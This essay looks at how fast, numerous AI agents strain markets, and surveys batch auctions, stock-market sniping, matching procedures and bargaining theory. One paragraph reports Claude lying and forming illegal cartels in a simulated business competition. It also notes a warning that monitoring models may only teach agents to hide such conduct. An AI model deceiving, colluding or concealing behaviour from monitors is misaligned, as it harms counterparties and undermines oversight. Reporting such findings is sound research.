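People could always make thirty false restaurant bookings by telephone, but few would bother. Hammond and colleagues argue that many social arrangements work only because people are limited in number and in what they can do. A restaurant can take bookings without a deposit because making a false one takes some effort. Agents remove that effort, and the harm comes mainly from how many bookings they can make rather than how fast they reply. The harm is old, and so is the obvious remedy, a deposit that people lose if they cancel late.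 But restaurants, councils and many others would have to discover which of their informal protections had stopped working, perhaps all at about the same time.

### Artificial settings and better training

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, small experiments and arguments by analogy. Hammond and colleagues say that most of the risks they describe have not yet emerged, and that their report almost entirely neglects the benefits of having many agents. Anthropic used copies of its own models, often with identical instructions. It expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. It also suggests that a shared forum where agents can agree on rules might prevent failures like the flooded job queue. None of the experiments compared fast agents with slow ones, so they don't show how much speed contributes to these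 failures.

The other reply is that developers can train agents to behave better. A programming experiment by Anthropic, which gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a fantasy game, provides some evidence for this. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code but got few of them into the shared version, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, shared files and still got most of its changes accepted, but the games were bad in every case.

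Training can also cause the problem. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Claude lied and formed illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic traced this to training in running a business and resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out of Opus 4.8. That is encouraging, but an agent that bargains with strangers needs to resist hostile ones. Anderson also warns that if bad behaviour still earns high rewards, adding another AI model to watch for it may only teach agents to hide it better.

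Instructions help most when the user wants the problem fixed. No shop wants its agent to sell below cost, and *Agent Bazaar* reports work on training agents to avoid such price spirals. But shops in a cartel profit from it, and a diner with thirty reservations is happy to have them. Neither the shops nor the diner have much reason to ask for a more restrained agent, so someone else would have to require it.

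In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose changing the market as well as the agents. Their proposals include charging agents for the costs they impose on others and placing a tiny tax on each interaction to discourage "brute-force negotiation tactics". At a tenth of a cent per message, the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's job queue would have cost $2,400, while three messages about a bicycle would cost less than a cent. But an agent that needed a thousand offers to find the best package would pay a dollar, and the tax on even a short exchange would use up a noticeable part of ARIA's £0.02 pollution contract. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such a tax has downsides.

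## The case that timing rules matter more than speed, and the evidence from stock markets

The third view of high-frequency negotiation is that markets should remove agents' reason to hurry, rather than tax messages so that agents send fewer. On this view, the harm comes mostly from markets that give the deal to whoever arrives first, and little of it from fast machines. Under that rule, an agent gains by being a millionth of a second quicker than its rivals, however fast they all are already. If the market collected offers for a second and then compared them on price, users could keep the low costs of automation and firms would have little reason to race.

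The evidence comes mainly from stock markets, where computers have competed on speed for about two decades. Most of it is about quicker replies, with much less about making more offers per deal or making more deals.

### First come, first served

Most stock exchanges use a continuous order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell that the exchange updates each time a message arrives. Suppose a share is worth $10.00. A market maker, a firm that earns money by standing ready to trade with anyone, offers to buy 100 shares at $9.98 and to sell 100 at $10.02. An investor who wants shares immediately pays $10.02. A more patient investor can post a bid of $9.99 and wait for a seller. The offer with the best price trades first, and if two offers have the same price, the earlier one does.

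The 4-cent gap between the market maker's prices is called the spread. An investor who buys a share and later sells it loses 4 cents to the spread, even if the share's value never changes. Excluding direct charges such as brokers' commissions, spreads make up most of the cost of trading, according to *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022). Researchers therefore judge trading rules largely by whether they widen or narrow spreads.

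### What automation gave investors

Automation narrowed spreads, at least at first. Until 2003, staff called specialists at the New York Stock Exchange updated the best available prices by hand. The exchange then automated these updates, a few stocks at a time. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used that gradual rollout to separate the effect of automation from other changes in the market. Trading programs got quicker feedback and sent more messages, and spreads narrowed, particularly for large companies. This is good evidence that computers lowered investors' costs. But the rollout replaced manual updates with automatic ones, so it doesn't show what investors gain when machines go from a thousandth of a second to a millionth.

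Fast trading also helps prices absorb news. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) cites several studies, including Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), showing that fast strategies often make prices more accurate. It also cites the 2014 study as showing that sophisticated traders act on signals such as an imbalance between buy and sell orders, and that whoever posted the old price loses money to them. A more accurate price is useful to anyone deciding whether to buy a share, but few investors can benefit from having it a few microseconds sooner.

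### What the race costs

Budish, Cramton and Shim made the main case against the continuous order book in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They studied a futures contract and a fund called SPY, which both follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Their prices move together over longer periods, but this link breaks down over a millisecond, as Romero (2015) explains in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*. When one price jumps, the other is briefly out of date, and a fast firm can buy at the old price.

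As firms spent more on better equipment, the gaps closed faster and faster but remained just as profitable, even though competition would normally shrink a profit like this. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the research, covers 2005 to 2011 and concludes that competition raised the speed a firm needed without reducing the size or frequency of the gaps.

Speed alone can't protect the market maker either. Suppose five equally fast firms, including the market maker, are watching the $10 share when public news raises its value to $10.10. The market maker sends a message to cancel its old offer at $10.02, while the other four send orders to buy at that price. The exchange has to process one message first, and the chance that it comes from one of the other four is 4/5, or (*N* − 1)/*N* with *N* firms. These odds stay the same if all the firms become a thousand times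 faster. Traders call buying at the outdated price sniping. It costs the market maker 8 cents a share, so the expected loss on 100 shares is $6.40. An ordinary customer who trades 100 shares brings in only $2, half the spread on each share. The market maker therefore needs more than three such customers to cover the expected loss from one piece of news, or it has to widen the spread.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races directly, using the messages that firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data show only successful trades, so they leave out the firms that lost a race. The messages also include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. According to NBER's summary of the study, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data covered 2.2 billion messages for companies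 in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had about one race a minute. Races most commonly lasted five to ten millionths of a second. They made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only half the smallest possible price change, but races were so frequent that they acted like a tax of about 0.005% on all trading, or 50 cents on a $10,000 purchase. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating these races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide.

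Fifty cents is a small loss for someone who buys shares once a year. The global figure is only a rough guide, because it extends results from one exchange in 2015 to markets with different rules. The London measurements themselves are strong evidence that the races happen and that investors pay for them. They also counter the claim that competition will eventually solve the problem, since dozens of rival machines were already competing.

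### How a batch auction removes the advantage

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, treats them as if they had arrived together and finds one price at which to trade. They favour an interval of between a fraction of a second and a few seconds.

Now the same $10 share trades in a market with one-second batches. News arrives 0.4 seconds into the interval. Five microseconds later, a fast firm bids for 100 shares at up to $10.09. The market maker needs ten microseconds to cancel its $10.02 offer and replace it with one at $10.11. In a continuous market, the fast firm would already have bought 100 shares at $10.02 and made $8. In the batch auction, nothing trades until the second ends. By then the old offer is gone and nobody is willing to sell below $10.11, so the fast firm's bid goes unfilled and it makes no profit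 from its five-microsecond lead.

Suppose instead that the market maker misses the news and leaves the old offer in place. Three firms notice and each bid for 100 shares, at up to $10.05, $10.07 and $10.09. The exchange looks for a price at which the number of shares wanted equals the number on offer.

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|
| $10.03 | 300 | 100 |
| $10.06 | 200 | 100 |
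| $10.08 | 100 | 100 |
| $10.10 | 0 | 100 |

The firm with the highest bid buys all 100 shares at $10.08. It makes $2 instead of $8, and the market maker receives $6 more than it would have at the old offer price. A firm has to pay more to win, and arriving earlier doesn't help.

A lead of five microseconds could still matter if news arrived in the last few microseconds of the interval, when the fast firm could get its order in and the market maker could not. With one-second batches and news arriving at random, this would happen for about one in 200,000 pieces of news. It happens more often as the interval gets shorter, so very short batches bring back the race for speed.

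Batch auctions also have drawbacks. Investors have to wait, and they don't know until the end whether they have traded. Eibelshäuser and Smetak identify a less obvious drawback when some traders know things that others don't. Market makers treat each buy order as evidence that the share is worth more, but in a batch auction they have to set prices before seeing how many orders there are.

Suppose a share will be worth $11 if one buyer arrives and $12 if two do, and both are equally likely. A seller could offer one share at $11 and another at $12. Everyone in the auction pays the price of the last share sold, so the seller would break even in both cases. The seller does better by asking $11.50 for the first share, which earns 50 cents if one buyer arrives, while two buyers would still pay $12 each. A rival who undercuts at $11.40 would make 40 cents with one buyer but lose 50 cents with two,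 because the price would then be $11.50 for a share worth $12. The rival would lose money on average, so competition doesn't remove the extra charge.

In Eibelshäuser and Smetak's model, this makes batch auctions more expensive than continuous trading when markets are busy and private information is common compared with public news. They propose letting traders make their offers depend on how far demand exceeds supply, which removes the extra charge in the model. The result is therefore more a criticism of one kind of auction than a defence of racing, but it does show that an exchange can eliminate sniping and still leave investors worse off.

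### How often a market should trade

In *What is the Optimal Trading Frequency in Financial Markets?*, Du and Zhu (2016) look for the interval between rounds of trading that gets shares to the people who value them most, leaving aside the money firms spend on speed. In their model, three or more traders meet in a series of auctions. The traders receive news about the share and about their own reasons for owning it, and they know that a large order will move the price against them.

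Frequent auctions let traders respond sooner to news, but they also encourage traders to trade less in each auction. Suppose an investor wants to sell 10,000 shares, but selling them all at once would push the price down. If there is one auction a day, waiting means holding the shares for another day, so the investor sells a large part of them today. If the next auction is a second away, it makes sense to sell only a few hundred now. Everyone else reasons the same way, so each auction moves fewer shares to people who value them more. Du and Zhu prove that, until more news arrives, the additional auctions don't make up for this loss.

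The best frequency therefore depends on when news arrives. If all the important news comes at noon, one auction at noon is ideal, provided the traders start out alike. An additional auction at half past twelve has no news to respond to and only gives traders a reason to hold back at noon. With unpredictable news, the market has to open more often because nobody knows when it will be needed. Du and Zhu show that the best number of auctions per hour is then greater than

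(*nα*/2 − 1/3) × *μ*,

where *n* is the number of traders, *μ* is the average number of pieces of news per hour, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as traders worry more that others know something they don't. In their calculations the true optimum is very close to this lower limit.

With 20 traders, an *α* of 0.8 and news twice an hour, the formula gives about 15 auctions an hour, or one every four minutes. With 1,000 traders and news every minute, it gives nearly seven auctions a second. Du and Zhu fitted the model to four heavily traded futures contracts and 146 American stocks. For the futures and the upper half of the stocks, the best frequency ranged from a few auctions a second to a few thousand. For small companies with few investors and little news, it was one auction every few seconds or minutes. Du and Zhu warn that only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

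Other models lead to similar conclusions in different ways. In Fricke and Gerig's *Too Fast or Too Slow?* (2015), the best interval depends partly on how much a share's price moves and how heavily people trade it. Eibelshäuser and Smetak report that the paper's estimate from American data was about half a second. No single interval is right for every stock, so one probably wouldn't suit bicycles, electricity and office leases either.

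### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

Taiwan's stock exchange provides real-market evidence on these ideas because it used batch auctions long after other large exchanges had adopted continuous trading. Between 2010 and 2014, it shortened the interval between auctions in four steps from 25 seconds to 5. Twu and Wang (2018) found in *Call auction frequency and market quality* that the market worked better overall as a result. On 23 March 2020, the exchange replaced the five-second auctions with continuous trading.

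The switch took place while share prices were collapsing as COVID-19 spread. Taipei Times (2020) reported that day that the sell-off had wiped out $340 billion of market value in two weeks. This makes the effects of the switch hard to study, because any change in trading costs could have come from the pandemic.

Indriawan and colleagues dealt with this by matching 100 of Taiwan's largest stocks with similar stocks in South Korea, where the trading rules stayed the same. They compared November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020, leaving out the worst of the panic. Relative to the Korean stocks, market makers' losses from prices moving against them just after a trade rose 36.4%, which is the effect sniping should have. The rest of the spread, which covers market makers' other costs and their profit, fell 10.9%. Investors' total cost, measured by the spread they actually paid, rose 5.1%,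 and trading volume rose 5.8%.

The evidence that market makers' losses rose is more convincing than the evidence that the total spread rose. Measured against the original averages, the losses grew by about 1.7 basis points (hundredths of a percent), while the rest of the spread shrank by about 1.9. Together, those changes would make trading very slightly cheaper, but the separate estimate for the total shows an increase of about 1.1. Separate statistical estimates needn't add up exactly, and the unadjusted total also rose, from 22.4 to 23.5 basis points. Still, the overall effect on investors was clearly small, and it was zero for the least traded third of the sample.

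Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion. Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it has a commercial interest in how exchanges handle orders. The firm compared the year before the switch with the year after, using Hong Kong as a control, and found that the number of shares on offer near the current price more than doubled. It estimated that investors saved between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year.

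Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. Batch auctions have no published spread, so Citadel Securities used price movements over two minutes as a substitute. Its lower savings figure comes from a fall of 0.08 basis points in that measure, multiplied by a year of trading. Indriawan and colleagues instead estimated the spread from the orders left over after each auction. Citadel Securities also subtracted Hong Kong's 80% rise in trading from Taiwan's 95% rise to get a 15% increase in volume. The correct method is to divide 1.95 by 1.80, which gives an increase of about 8%, not far from the other study's 5.8%.

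The study by Indriawan and colleagues has the better design because it matched individual stocks and avoided the months around the crash. Eibelshäuser and Smetak report that another study of the switch, by Riccò and Wang, also found lower spreads under the batch auctions. In a later version of the paper by Indriawan and colleagues, which the University of Technology Sydney announced for a seminar in December 2022, sniping rose by more than ordinary trading fell after the switch. A rise in volume is therefore poor evidence that investors were better off.

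No study of Taiwan can completely isolate the effect of the timing rule, because the exchange made other changes on the same day. It introduced new order types, including one that is cancelled unless it can trade immediately, and adjusted its pauses for sudden price movements, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading to be implemented on March 23, 2020* (2018).

The results also seem at odds with Du and Zhu, who found that heavily traded stocks should trade very often. In Taiwan, continuous trading raised costs most for those stocks. The findings probably differ because Du and Zhu don't account for sniping. Even at its fastest, their market is a series of auctions in which everyone pays the same price, rather than an order book that serves whoever comes first. A heavily traded stock could well benefit from ten auctions a second and still be harmed by continuous trading,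 where traders race to be first.

### Slowing only some traders

An exchange can also keep the continuous order book and add a speed bump, a deliberate delay on incoming messages. If it delays every message by a thousandth of a second, the order of arrival stays the same and the fastest firm still wins. The delay protects market makers from snipers only if market makers can cancel or change an old offer without waiting. But with this one-sided delay, a genuine investor who tries to buy at an advertised price may also find that the market maker has withdrawn it.

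Some American traders send orders by microwave, which is quicker than cable but works badly in wet weather, so rain provides a rough test of slowing the fastest firms. Indriawan and colleagues cite a study by Shkilko and Sokolov in which spreads fell by 2.6% when rain disrupted these links. They also cite evidence that speed can help, with spreads falling by 2.0% in Sweden when market makers got faster connections and by 10% in Japan after an upgrade made the whole exchange faster. These findings are compatible if what matters is who gets the extra speed. A market maker with a faster connection can keep its prices up to date and offer a better deal, while a faster sniper makes it more expensive to do so.

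Few exchanges use batching, despite its promise. Periodic auctions made up only about 1.5% of European trading in January 2019, as Eibelshäuser and Smetak note. One reason is that exchanges make money from the race for speed. They charge fees on each trade, including trades by snipers, and sell faster data and space for firms' computers next to their own. An online marketplace that took a commission on every deal between agents would have a similar reason to prefer more deals over better ones.

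### What carries over to negotiated goods

Sniping requires a standing offer that anyone can accept, public news that makes the offer out of date, and a rule that serves the first to respond. Stock exchanges meet all three conditions, but a private negotiation over a used bicycle meets none, since the seller can reject an offer, compare it with others or ask the buyer to wait. The costs that Aquilina and colleagues measured in London are therefore very weak evidence about ordinary haggling.

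The evidence from stock markets is more relevant to goods with list prices. Suppose a hotel offers fifty rooms at $120 for a weekend in June, and a singer announces a concert nearby. Agents could book every room within a second, before the hotel changed its price, and resell them at $300. The hotel would have to raise its usual prices to cover such losses, or stop promising to honour them. If it collected requests for ten minutes before confirming any, it could notice the concert and change the price. It could also allocate the rooms by lottery. Neither would inconvenience most people, because very few need to know within ten minutes whether they have a room in June.

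Batching works best when the goods are interchangeable. The exchange can find one price for 300 share orders because each buyer wants the same thing. With a single used bicycle, a batch auction becomes an ordinary sealed auction in which the seller collects bids until six o'clock and takes the highest. That still removes the advantage of replying first. Batching is harder when offers differ in more than price. A workshop with bids of $940 for a table in two weeks and $975 for one next week has to decide what a week is worth before it can rank them, and the two agents can't discover a better package if each bid is submitted only once. A marketplace could let agents negotiate for an hour and accept nothing until the end, so they could explore different packages without an advantage for replying first.

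Private information is also more common in these markets. Most news about a large company reaches everyone at once, but only the seller may know that the bicycle's frame is cracked. Eibelshäuser and Smetak's objection to batch auctions is strongest when private information matters more than public news, so a marketplace for used goods couldn't copy the stock market design and expect lower costs.

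How long to wait depends on the deal. Five seconds is enough to stop a race between computers but gives a person no time to check anything. A batch that closes each evening would let users review the proposed terms, but Krier's delivery truck needs an answer almost at once. Du and Zhu's model suggests that goods with few buyers and little news should trade slowly, and most of what households buy fits that description. But the model covers goods that can be divided into any amount and needs at least three traders, so it can't be used to decide how often one buyer and one seller should exchange offers.

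Timing rules also do little about the other kinds of speed. An agent can still prepare bids for a thousand auctions at once, or submit twenty bids under different names. The agents in Anthropic's job queue kept asking for a slot because one could open at any moment. A draw once a minute would have removed that reason, but without a limit of one entry per agent, they would have filled the draw with duplicates, and the queue would still have needed a fee or a cap. If a user's own agent tends to accept the first decent offer, sellers will race to be first whatever the marketplace's rules are.

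### Matching agents without a race

Some markets, such as those for nursery places, have no price to adjust, so the rule for accepting offers mostly determines who gets what. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the same job at a bakery, which prefers Ben, and either would take a job at a café as a second choice. Ana applies at 9:00 and Ben at 9:05. If the bakery has to answer at once, it hires Ana, and Ben goes to the café. The bakery and Ben would then both prefer each other to the match they got. Economists call them a blocking pair. A set of matches is stable if it has no blocking pair and nobody in it would rather be unmatched.

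A procedure called deferred acceptance prevents this. The bakery keeps Ana's application but doesn't commit. When Ben applies, it keeps Ben's instead and rejects Ana, who applies to the café. No match is final until the applications stop. The result is stable, and Ana gains nothing by applying five minutes earlier. Like a batch auction, deferred acceptance delays the decision so that employers can choose on merit.

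Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested five such procedures on AI agents. Each market had five agents on each side, in roles such as job seekers and companies or parents and nursery schools. In the versions with free negotiation, the agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds and could apply, accept or reject as they went. In the others, each agent on the applying side submitted a ranking, and a fixed procedure matched the two sides. The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination of market, setting and preferences.

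The fixed procedures generally produced more stable and more efficient matches than free negotiation, even though the agents knew everyone's preferences and had 30 rounds to use them. This suggests that agents won't necessarily find good arrangements just by talking more. The experiment doesn't show whether free negotiation would do even worse in a market with private preferences, or better because talking would then reveal useful information.

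It also found that AI agents gave their true rankings considerably more often than people do. Hoshino and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which only 45% to 55% of people were honest under deferred acceptance, although lying could not help them. People often suspect a trick or don't understand the procedure. Agents seem less prone to this, which would make carefully designed markets work better with agents than with people. However, one procedure that gives applicants no reason to lie did not always produce more honesty than another that sometimes does, so theory only partly predicted how agents behaved.

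The experiment supports the claim that rules matter, but it didn't compare fast agents with slow ones. Every agent had the same number of rounds, and no money changed hands. The researchers also gave the agents their preferences, so the agents didn't have to work out what a real person wanted. If the rankings were as unreliable as those in Project Swap, many people would still get the wrong book even if the procedure followed the rankings perfectly.

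## What bargaining theory says about faster offers

A stock exchange can impose timing rules because everyone trades through it, but two agents haggling over a bicycle set the pace of their own offers. Since the early 1980s, economists have modeled how such negotiations should go between rational parties, and many of their models include the time between offers. The models assume that each side calculates perfectly and knows what the deal is worth to it. That isn't quite true of people or AI agents, so the models are better guides to the direction of an effect than to its size.

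### Taking turns

Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model in 1982. Two sides divide a surplus whose size they both know. One proposes a split, and the other accepts it or makes a counteroffer. This can go on forever, but both sides have a reason to settle because a gain is worth less to them the later it comes. The discount factor, δ, is the value of a gain one round later as a fraction of its value now. If δ is 0.9, getting $10 next round is as good as getting $9 today. Most people would give up more to avoid waiting a month than to avoid waiting a minute, so δ approaches 1 as rounds get shorter.

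Let *x* be the share that side 1 keeps when it makes the offer, and *y* the share that side 2 keeps when it does. Side 1 has to leave side 2 as much as side 2 could get by refusing. That is *y* one round later, which is worth δ₂*y* now, so 1 − *x* = δ₂*y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*. Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

Both sides can work this out in advance, so they agree on the first offer. If they are equally patient, the share of the surplus that goes to the side making the first offer simplifies to 1/(1 + δ), which is 67% when δ is 0.5, 53% when it is 0.9 and almost exactly half when it is 0.999. For the bicycle, with a surplus of $60 between the seller's $40 and the buyer's $100, a δ of 0.9 gives a price of $71.58 if the seller goes first and $68.42 if the buyer does. At 0.999, the price is within two cents of $70 either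 way.

Faster offers remove the advantage of going first but not the advantage of being patient. Suppose each day of delay reduces the buyer's gain by 2% and the seller's by 1%. With one offer a day, the price is $80.27 if the seller starts and $79.87 if the buyer does. With one offer a second, it is about $80 whoever starts. The seller gets about two-thirds of the surplus at either speed. Quick replies protect an impatient buyer from a seller who is slow to answer, but the seller can stall just as well by instantly rejecting one offer after another.

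The split also depends on whether waiting costs a fixed sum or a percentage of the gain. In the original bicycle example, the buyer paid a fixed $5 a day in bus fares. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that with fixed costs, the side with the lower cost gets practically everything. A seller who pays $1 a day for storage could hold out for nearly $100, no matter how fast the offers come. Real people would probably resist such a lopsided deal. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* found that fairness and learning, as well as rational calculation, affected the outcome.

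The model's prediction no longer holds at very high speeds. At an interest rate of 10% a year, waiting one second for a $60 gain costs about two ten-millionths of a dollar, and agents that bargain in whole cents can't make concessions that small. Binmore and colleagues show that if two sides must split a dollar in whole cents and δ is above 0.99, any split can be a rational outcome. They didn't think this mattered much in practice, because they judged that bargainers usually measure money more finely than time. But agents that reply every second measure time more finely than money. The split would then depend on what each agent expects the other to insist on, rather than on the cost of waiting.

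### Having somewhere else to go

In this model, contacting more partners changes the price only if one of them offers better terms than the current negotiation would produce. Suppose an equally patient buyer and seller would settle at $70. If another seller offers an equally good bicycle for $80, the buyer has no credible threat to leave, so the price stays at $70. The $50 rival offer in the earlier example lowers the price to $50, but no further.

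This assumes that a side must hear the other's latest offer before it can leave. Binmore and colleagues describe Avner Shaked's work on markets they call "high tech", where people make binding deals quickly over the telephone. A bargainer in these markets can leave as soon as the other side refuses, so it can present any offer as final. The other side believes the threat to leave in only some of the model's outcomes. Small changes to the order of moves can therefore matter more than speed.

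### A seller who cannot hold a price

The theoretical argument most favorable to buyers comes from Ronald Coase, whose ideas about transaction costs underlie Krier's case for AI bargaining. In *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), Coase considered a seller with no competitors and a product that people buy only once. Such a seller would normally charge a high price, but Coase argued that it would lose the power to do so if it could cut its price quickly and couldn't promise not to.

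An example adapted from *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* (Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson, 1985) shows why. Suppose 100 keen buyers would pay up to $30 for a video course, another 100 people would pay up to $10, and extra copies cost nothing. If the seller had to choose one price forever, it would charge $30 and earn $3,000. But once the keen buyers have bought, the seller will want to drop the price to $10 and sell to everyone else. The keen buyers foresee this, so they won't pay $30. If δ is 0.5, they will pay $20, because waiting for the $10 price would gain them $20 later, which is worth only $10 now. If δ is 0.9, they will pay $12. If it is 0.99, they will pay $10.20, and the seller's revenue drops to just over $2,000.

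Gul and colleagues proved a general version of this result. In a common example, buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the product costs nothing to make. A formula in Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 12*, simplifies to an opening price of

*s* / (1 + *s*), where *s* = √(1 − δ).

The price is 0.50 when δ is 0, 0.09 when it is 0.99 and 0.01 when it is 0.9999. Buyers gain because they pay less and almost everyone who wants the product gets it early. At a fixed price of 0.50, half of them would not get it.

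Stating the time between offers makes the numbers easier to interpret. The survey *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives the weekly and daily figures below, for an interest rate of 10% a year. The other rows apply the same formula, with $100 as the most any buyer would pay.

| Time between offers | Opening price |
|---|---|
| One offer only | $50.00 |
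| One week | $4.20 |
| One day | $1.63 |
| One hour | $0.34 |
| One second | less than 1 cent |

Most of the fall in price happens at speeds people can easily manage. Going from a single offer to weekly offers saves a buyer more than $45, while going from daily offers to one every second saves only another $1.62. If the theory described ordinary shops, sellers would have lost most of their pricing power long before AI agents existed.

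The buyer's agent can get this result without bargaining hard, by turning down offers until the price is low enough. Ausubel and colleagues describe a version in which both sides may make offers, and the buyer does best by never making a serious one, because that would reveal that the buyer is keen. They compare this to the right to remain silent. One agent in Project Deal did the opposite by announcing its user's $100 limit at the start.

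### Why real sellers keep their prices up

Electronic books come close to Coase's conditions because they last, copies cost almost nothing, and sellers can change prices quickly. Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026) reports a test by one of the blog's economists and Tim Groseclose, who used the prices of out-of-copyright e-books to estimate the cost of supplying one. Prices for other e-books began well above that cost and sometimes rose again later, and sales continued over many periods. The theory predicts that prices will drop almost to cost immediately, so these results are strong evidence against applying it directly to real shops.

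The two economists disagree about the reason. One thinks firms can simply decide on a price and stick to it. Groseclose prefers an explanation from a model by Simon Board and Marek Pycia, which is based on buyers' alternatives. Suppose buyers value an e-book at anything from $0 to $100, and borrowing something similar from the library is worth $10 to each of them. The seller will never cut the price further than it needs to win over the least keen buyer still waiting, so that buyer gains nothing by waiting and goes to the library now. The same is true of the next least keen buyer, and so on. Nobody waits, so the seller has no one to cut the price for and can charge $45.

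This matters for AI agents because they are good at finding alternatives. An agent that leaves at the first disappointing price gives up the pressure that buyers put on a seller by waiting. If the alternatives are good, the buyer may still be better off taking one, but an agent can't count on getting the full benefit of both bargaining quickly with one seller and searching among many.

A seller can also keep prices high through its reputation. Wolitzky describes outcomes in which a seller lowers its price very slowly. If it ever cuts faster, buyers decide that it will keep cutting, and they wait until the price is close to zero. The faster the seller can make offers, the more that collapse would hurt it, so it has more reason to lower its price slowly. This works only if some buyers value the product at barely more than it costs to make, but that is true of many products. Faster offers can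 therefore help a seller keep nearly its full monopoly profit, even though they weaken it in another outcome of the same model.

Other conditions limit the theory. Kahn (1986), in *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs*, found that a seller whose costs rise with the pace of production keeps some of its power, because serving everyone at once would cost too much. That description fits a furniture workshop that pays overtime better than a seller of video courses. Gul and colleagues also assume that no new buyers arrive, which rules out groceries and most other regular shopping. Two or more sellers may also be able to keep prices high by threatening each other with a price war.

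### Software that can keep its word

Coase's result depends on the seller being unable to make a binding promise about future prices. A seller that can make one should charge the high price and never lower it, as the economist Nancy Stokey showed in 1979. For the video course, that would mean charging $30 instead of about $10.

People find it hard to make such promises believable, since a shopkeeper who says "this is my final offer" can change their mind a minute later. Software could make the promise more believable, for instance if the seller's agent ran on secure hardware and the buyer's agent could check that nobody was able to change the seller's minimum price. The tools that ARIA is funding to help agents trust each other could also let a seller prove that it will never offer a discount.

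Buyers would need good evidence that a seller has committed itself. In a model by Kim, buyers can't tell whether it has, and even a committed seller charges the competitive price unless buyers think commitment is likely enough. A label such as "fixed-price agent" would therefore achieve little if the firm could log in and change the price. The firm would have to give up its ability to correct the agent, which is a serious drawback if there is a mistake to fix or the market changes.

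How long a commitment lasts also matters. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) studies bargainers who can visibly commit to a share for only one round at a time. As these commitments become almost free to make, the advantage moves from whoever makes the first offer to the other side, who gets 1/(1 + δ), though this is still about half when rounds are very short. An agent that can make another offer a second later gains little from a one-second commitment and is in a much weaker position than an agent with a permanent minimum price.

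If both sides can commit, or can convincingly pretend to, they may get stuck, like the stubborn bicycle agents that insisted on $80 and $60. If those agents can in fact give in, the first to do so loses $20 to the other, and each day of deadlock costs each side $5. Wolitzky sets out the standard model of such a contest, known as a war of attrition. In its symmetric solution, each side gives in at a rate that makes the other indifferent between holding out and conceding, which here is about a 25% chance per day. The deadlock lasts two days on average and costs each side $10, so together they waste as much as the $20 they were fighting over.

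Faster replies don't shorten this standoff, because each agent is waiting for the other user's costs to build up. Lowering the daily cost doesn't help either. If a day of deadlock costs each side five cents instead of $5, the average standoff lasts 200 days and still costs each side $10. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, likewise found that rational bargainers with full information can face delays whose length depends on what the two sides can do to each other while they disagree, not on the discount factor.

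### Good deals that fail at any speed

Most bargainers don't know each other's limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that, as a result, some deals that would benefit both sides fail under any bargaining procedure. Their theorem applies when the two sides aren't sure a deal is worthwhile, take part voluntarily and receive no outside subsidy.

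A buyer who would pay up to $60 can often get a better price by acting like someone who would pay only $50. If everyone bluffs like this, some buyers and sellers who would both gain from a trade will fail to agree.

Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no procedure can avoid this by imagining a mediator who privately asks each side for its limit and then bargains exactly as that side would have done. The mediator can reproduce the result of any negotiation, whether it takes one offer or a million, so they only need to show that no mediator can make every good deal happen while giving both sides a reason to tell the truth. An AI agent that asks for its user's limit and then haggles on the user's behalf does much the same job and faces the same constraint.

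In an example by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, the seller's limit and the buyer's limit are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. Both sides name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. In the solution that produces the largest gains, the seller asks for two-thirds of their limit plus $25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of theirs plus $8.33.

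If the seller's limit is $40 and the buyer's is $100, the seller asks for $51.67, the buyer offers $75, and they trade at $63.33. If the buyer's limit is $60 instead, the buyer offers only $48.33, and they miss a deal that would have gained them $20 in total. They trade only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain, so the two sides still capture about 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure without a subsidy can capture more in this example.

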